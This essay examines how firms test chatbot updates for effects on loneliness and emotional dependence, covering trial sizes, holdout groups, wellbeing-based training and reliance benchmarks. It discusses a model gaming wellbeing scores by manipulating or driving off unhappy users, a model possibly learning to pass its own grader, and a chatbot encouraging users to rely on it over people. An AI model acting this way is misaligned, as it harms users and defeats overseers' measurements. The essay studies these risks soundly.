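A small trial, with 100 people in each group, has only about an 11% chance of detecting a true rise in loneliness of 0.1 SD. The result will usually be "no significant effect", with a margin of error of about 0.28 SD either way. Even an estimate of zero would then be compatible with a rise nearly three times as large.

It would be better to require a firm to show that any harm from an update is smaller than an agreed limit than to let it launch whenever a trial finds no significant harm, which gives it a reason to run as small a trial as possible. If the limit were 0.05 SD and the update were harmless, the firm would need about 6,280 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. A small trial would nearly always fail because its margin of error would be too wide.

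### Holdout groups in practice

A firm can look for slower effects by keeping a holdout group, a random group of users who stay on an older version for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities said about such tests at a day-long workshop. Most A/B tests in the industry last two weeks or less, although at least seven platforms have run single-feature tests lasting three months or longer.

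The experts thought short tests usually get the direction right. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But they named a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality, where the direction is more likely to reverse. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality controls, including weaker filters against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

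Flattery from a chatbot is arguably similar to clickbait, so short tests of personality changes may mislead. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. Their long-run outcomes are also business outcomes. Facebook learned that clickbait eventually reduced user activity, but it didn't learn whether its users were happier.

Short tests can get the size of an effect wrong too. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds smoothly, a two-week test captures less than a third of it. Effects on loneliness could take even longer to build if they depend on friends gradually falling out of touch.

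To measure wellbeing with a holdout, the firm would have to survey everyone in both groups, and it should give safety fixes to both. If the holdout group misses several updates, the comparison shows only the combined effect of those updates, so the firm needs a separate holdout group for any change it wants to judge individually.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains why it is risky to use language models as simulated users to avoid waiting for long-term outcomes. The simulated users have to predict what real users do in the short term, and that short-term behaviour has to predict what happens later. An error in either step can lead to the wrong decision. On the platforms, a simpler predictor, the early value of the outcome itself, was often hard to beat. If that holds for wellbeing, loneliness after one month is a better guide to loneliness after six months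 than a formula built from clicks.

### An update that people return to

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, half of whom open it on any given day. An update makes the model warmer and quicker to suggest another topic. In an A/B test with 50,000 people on each version, daily return rises from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. The firm's expert testers object that the model seems clingy. The firm delays the launch and runs the comparison for a month, with a holdout group on the old version. It surveys both groups, and 8,500 people in each reply:

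- Average wellbeing is the same on both versions, with a plausible range from 0.03 SD worse to 0.03 SD better on the new one.
- High emotional dependence is more common on the new version, at 5% compared with 4%. The plausible range for the increase is 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

Launching the update would give the firm about 100,000 more daily users and make about 100,000 more people highly dependent on the product. Many people could be in both groups. Dependence would also increase return visits, so the rise in those visits is poor evidence that the update is useful. The testers' objection deserves more weight than their small number suggests, because they identified a likely cause that engineers can change. The firm should keep the old default, remove the clinginess and test again.

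Serious harm from a delay could change that decision. Suppose the update also corrects a fault that gives 2,000 people a week dangerous advice about medicines, and retraining would take six weeks. Waiting would expose 12,000 people to the fault in order to avoid a modest rise in dependence. The firm should try to release the correction alone. If it can't, it should launch the update and fix the personality afterwards.

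The evidence needed also depends on how reversible the change is, which is easy to overestimate. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but restoring software doesn't undo an attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more interested in AI companionship after a month with a warmer chatbot, but not after a single session. A firm that launches the clingy version and withdraws it after two months will cause distress that it could have avoided by waiting. If an update only changes how the assistant formats tables, withdrawing it ends the problem, so the firm can launch it on much weaker evidence.

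The decision also depends on who the users are. Suppose the update raises the rate of high dependence by one percentage point, and the whole increase falls on the loneliest 5% of users. One in five of them has then become highly dependent because of the update. On a companion app where 40% of users are that lonely, the same reaction would raise the overall rate by eight points, or 800,000 people out of 10 million. An assistant might reasonably offer the warmer personality as an option, but a companion app should not release it in this form.

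The firm can only find this out if it surveys enough lonely people. With 8,500 replies per version, about 425 would come from lonely users, enough to detect a 20-point rise. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 lonely users per version, so the firm should invite extra lonely users to take part.

### Should firms train models on wellbeing scores?

If approval is a bad training target, wellbeing looks like the obvious replacement. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" comforts the person each time, and ratings of single replies would never count against it. But weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship.

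They describe three kinds of training signal that could do better, from cheapest to most expensive. A firm could reward replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. It could train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out from the way it starts, and use the predictions as rewards. Or it could follow up with people later and favour the conversations that left them with less regret. The first needs research showing that the behaviour improves lives, and the last takes weeks to produce each result.

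Wellbeing scores are also very noisy as a reward. Suppose people's scores at the start and end of a month have a correlation of 0.75, and one style of reply raises scores by 0.05 SD more than another. The style then explains only about 0.1% of the variation in how users' scores change. Jobs, illnesses, break-ups and careless answers explain the rest, so training on individual scores would often reward replies for unrelated events, such as a pay rise. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of this noise, so wellbeing scores are better suited to choosing between two finished versions than to rewarding single replies.

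A model trained to raise wellbeing scores can also learn to do so without improving anyone's life. It might remind people of happy memories just before the survey, persuade them that having no friends is normal, or irritate unhappy users until they leave and stop answering. Because the questionnaires already miss so much, a firm that trained on one would need a separate check, such as how often people see their friends. It should also send its surveys outside the app and include people who have left.

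Training on wellbeing would require closer monitoring of users. Anderson and colleagues want a wellbeing mode to detect repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress and lost sleep, which would mean tracking very private conversations. OpenAI already does something similar for safety by giving ChatGPT short summaries of relevant context from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note that a user is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them later.

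How much monitoring is acceptable should depend on how serious the harm is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that human reviewers could see conversations in which someone planned to hurt others and could refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. If privacy can be reason enough not to involve the police when someone's life may be at risk, a possible 0.1 SD difference in loneliness doesn't justify monitoring people without their consent.

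Training a model to improve wellbeing also means deciding whose idea of a good life it should serve. A novelist who has chosen a solitary year doesn't want her writing assistant to keep suggesting that she call a friend. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by making the coaching mode optional, having the model briefly explain why it disagrees, and letting users overrule it. They concede that labels and defaults can still steer people. Their safeguards would protect the novelist, but the people who would gain most from being challenged may be the least likely to choose a coach. It seems safer for the default model to treat wellbeing as a limit, and to make it a goal only for people who ask for that.

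### Tests of emotional reliance

Firms now test for emotional reliance before they release a model. OpenAI made this part of its standard safety testing in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes how a language model grades answers against the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 97% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50% for the August version.

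Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, while the automated test implied about 94% fewer than from the August GPT-5. GPT-4o was the more validating of the two older models, so if anything the clinicians should have seen the larger improvement. They may have judged harder conversations or applied a stricter standard. But OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to track its progress, so the model may partly have learned to score well on the automated test. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics; two people guessing at random could agree about half the time.

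OpenAI later added longer tests in which a simulated user presses the model over many messages. Its August 2026 report gives these scores for emotional reliance:

| Model | Score | Responses that broke the policy, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 39 |
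| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 35 |

Both new generations scored worse than the model they replaced, although updates to GPT-5.5 Instant had raised the score between the two releases. The test cases are deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the first drop, from 0.995 to 0.963, was not statistically significant. A drop that size would have been significant with a few hundred independent responses from each model. The test therefore probably uses a small number of conversations, which makes it a weak basis for approving a model.

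GPT-5.6 Sol also scored significantly worse on self-harm, falling from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI launched the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. That is better evidence than a rise in thumbs-up ratings would have been, because it concerns the harm itself. But the report doesn't give the size of those experiments, and an experiment has to be very large to detect a small change in something so rare. The launch seems at odds with OpenAI's promise of May 2025, though the company said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

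Independent tests apply stricter standards. For ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had ten models talk to simulated teenagers and adults, and another model judged the conversations. In the section on emotional dependence, the models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 35% of cases on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 59.7%. Almost every conversation failed the criterion on inviting further interaction, but a harmless follow-up question might also fail it. Other failures are more worrying. For example, when a simulated user complained about her sister, Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

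When the user was a teenager rather than an adult, the models were also 20 percentage points less likely to offer support without encouraging dependence. With three scenarios and ten models, the difference is about six conversations in 30, so it is a reason to test further rather than a firm result.

The automated judge's ratings matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This figure appears to come from just 36 conversations, nine for each of four criteria, none of which belong to the part of the benchmark that covers emotional dependence. The experts also thought only 20 of the 33 sets of examples they assessed were adequate tests of what they were meant to measure. It is therefore largely unknown how reliably the judge rates emotional dependence.

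Other researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic. *INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts based on Reddit users' accounts of their AI companions. *CompanionBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and English, uses a simulated user that was trained on real users' messages and confides more only if the chatbot responds well. It is meant to distinguish good support from mere warmth. That distinction matters because help and dependence often come from the same conversations. A test that penalised every sign of reliance would therefore penalise much of the help too. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which draws on users' own accounts, people tended to feel dependent on chatbots that had become a source of support.

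All of these tests measure how a model behaves, not what happens to its users, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge about their own. The closest any study comes to validating them is a trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which making a chatbot more relationship-seeking raised separation distress by 6 points out of 100 but did not measurably change emotional health. A behavioural test may therefore predict attachment but not wellbeing. OpenAI could check its own test by randomly assigning consenting adults to the June or August model for a few months and asking both groups about dependence, loneliness and time with friends.
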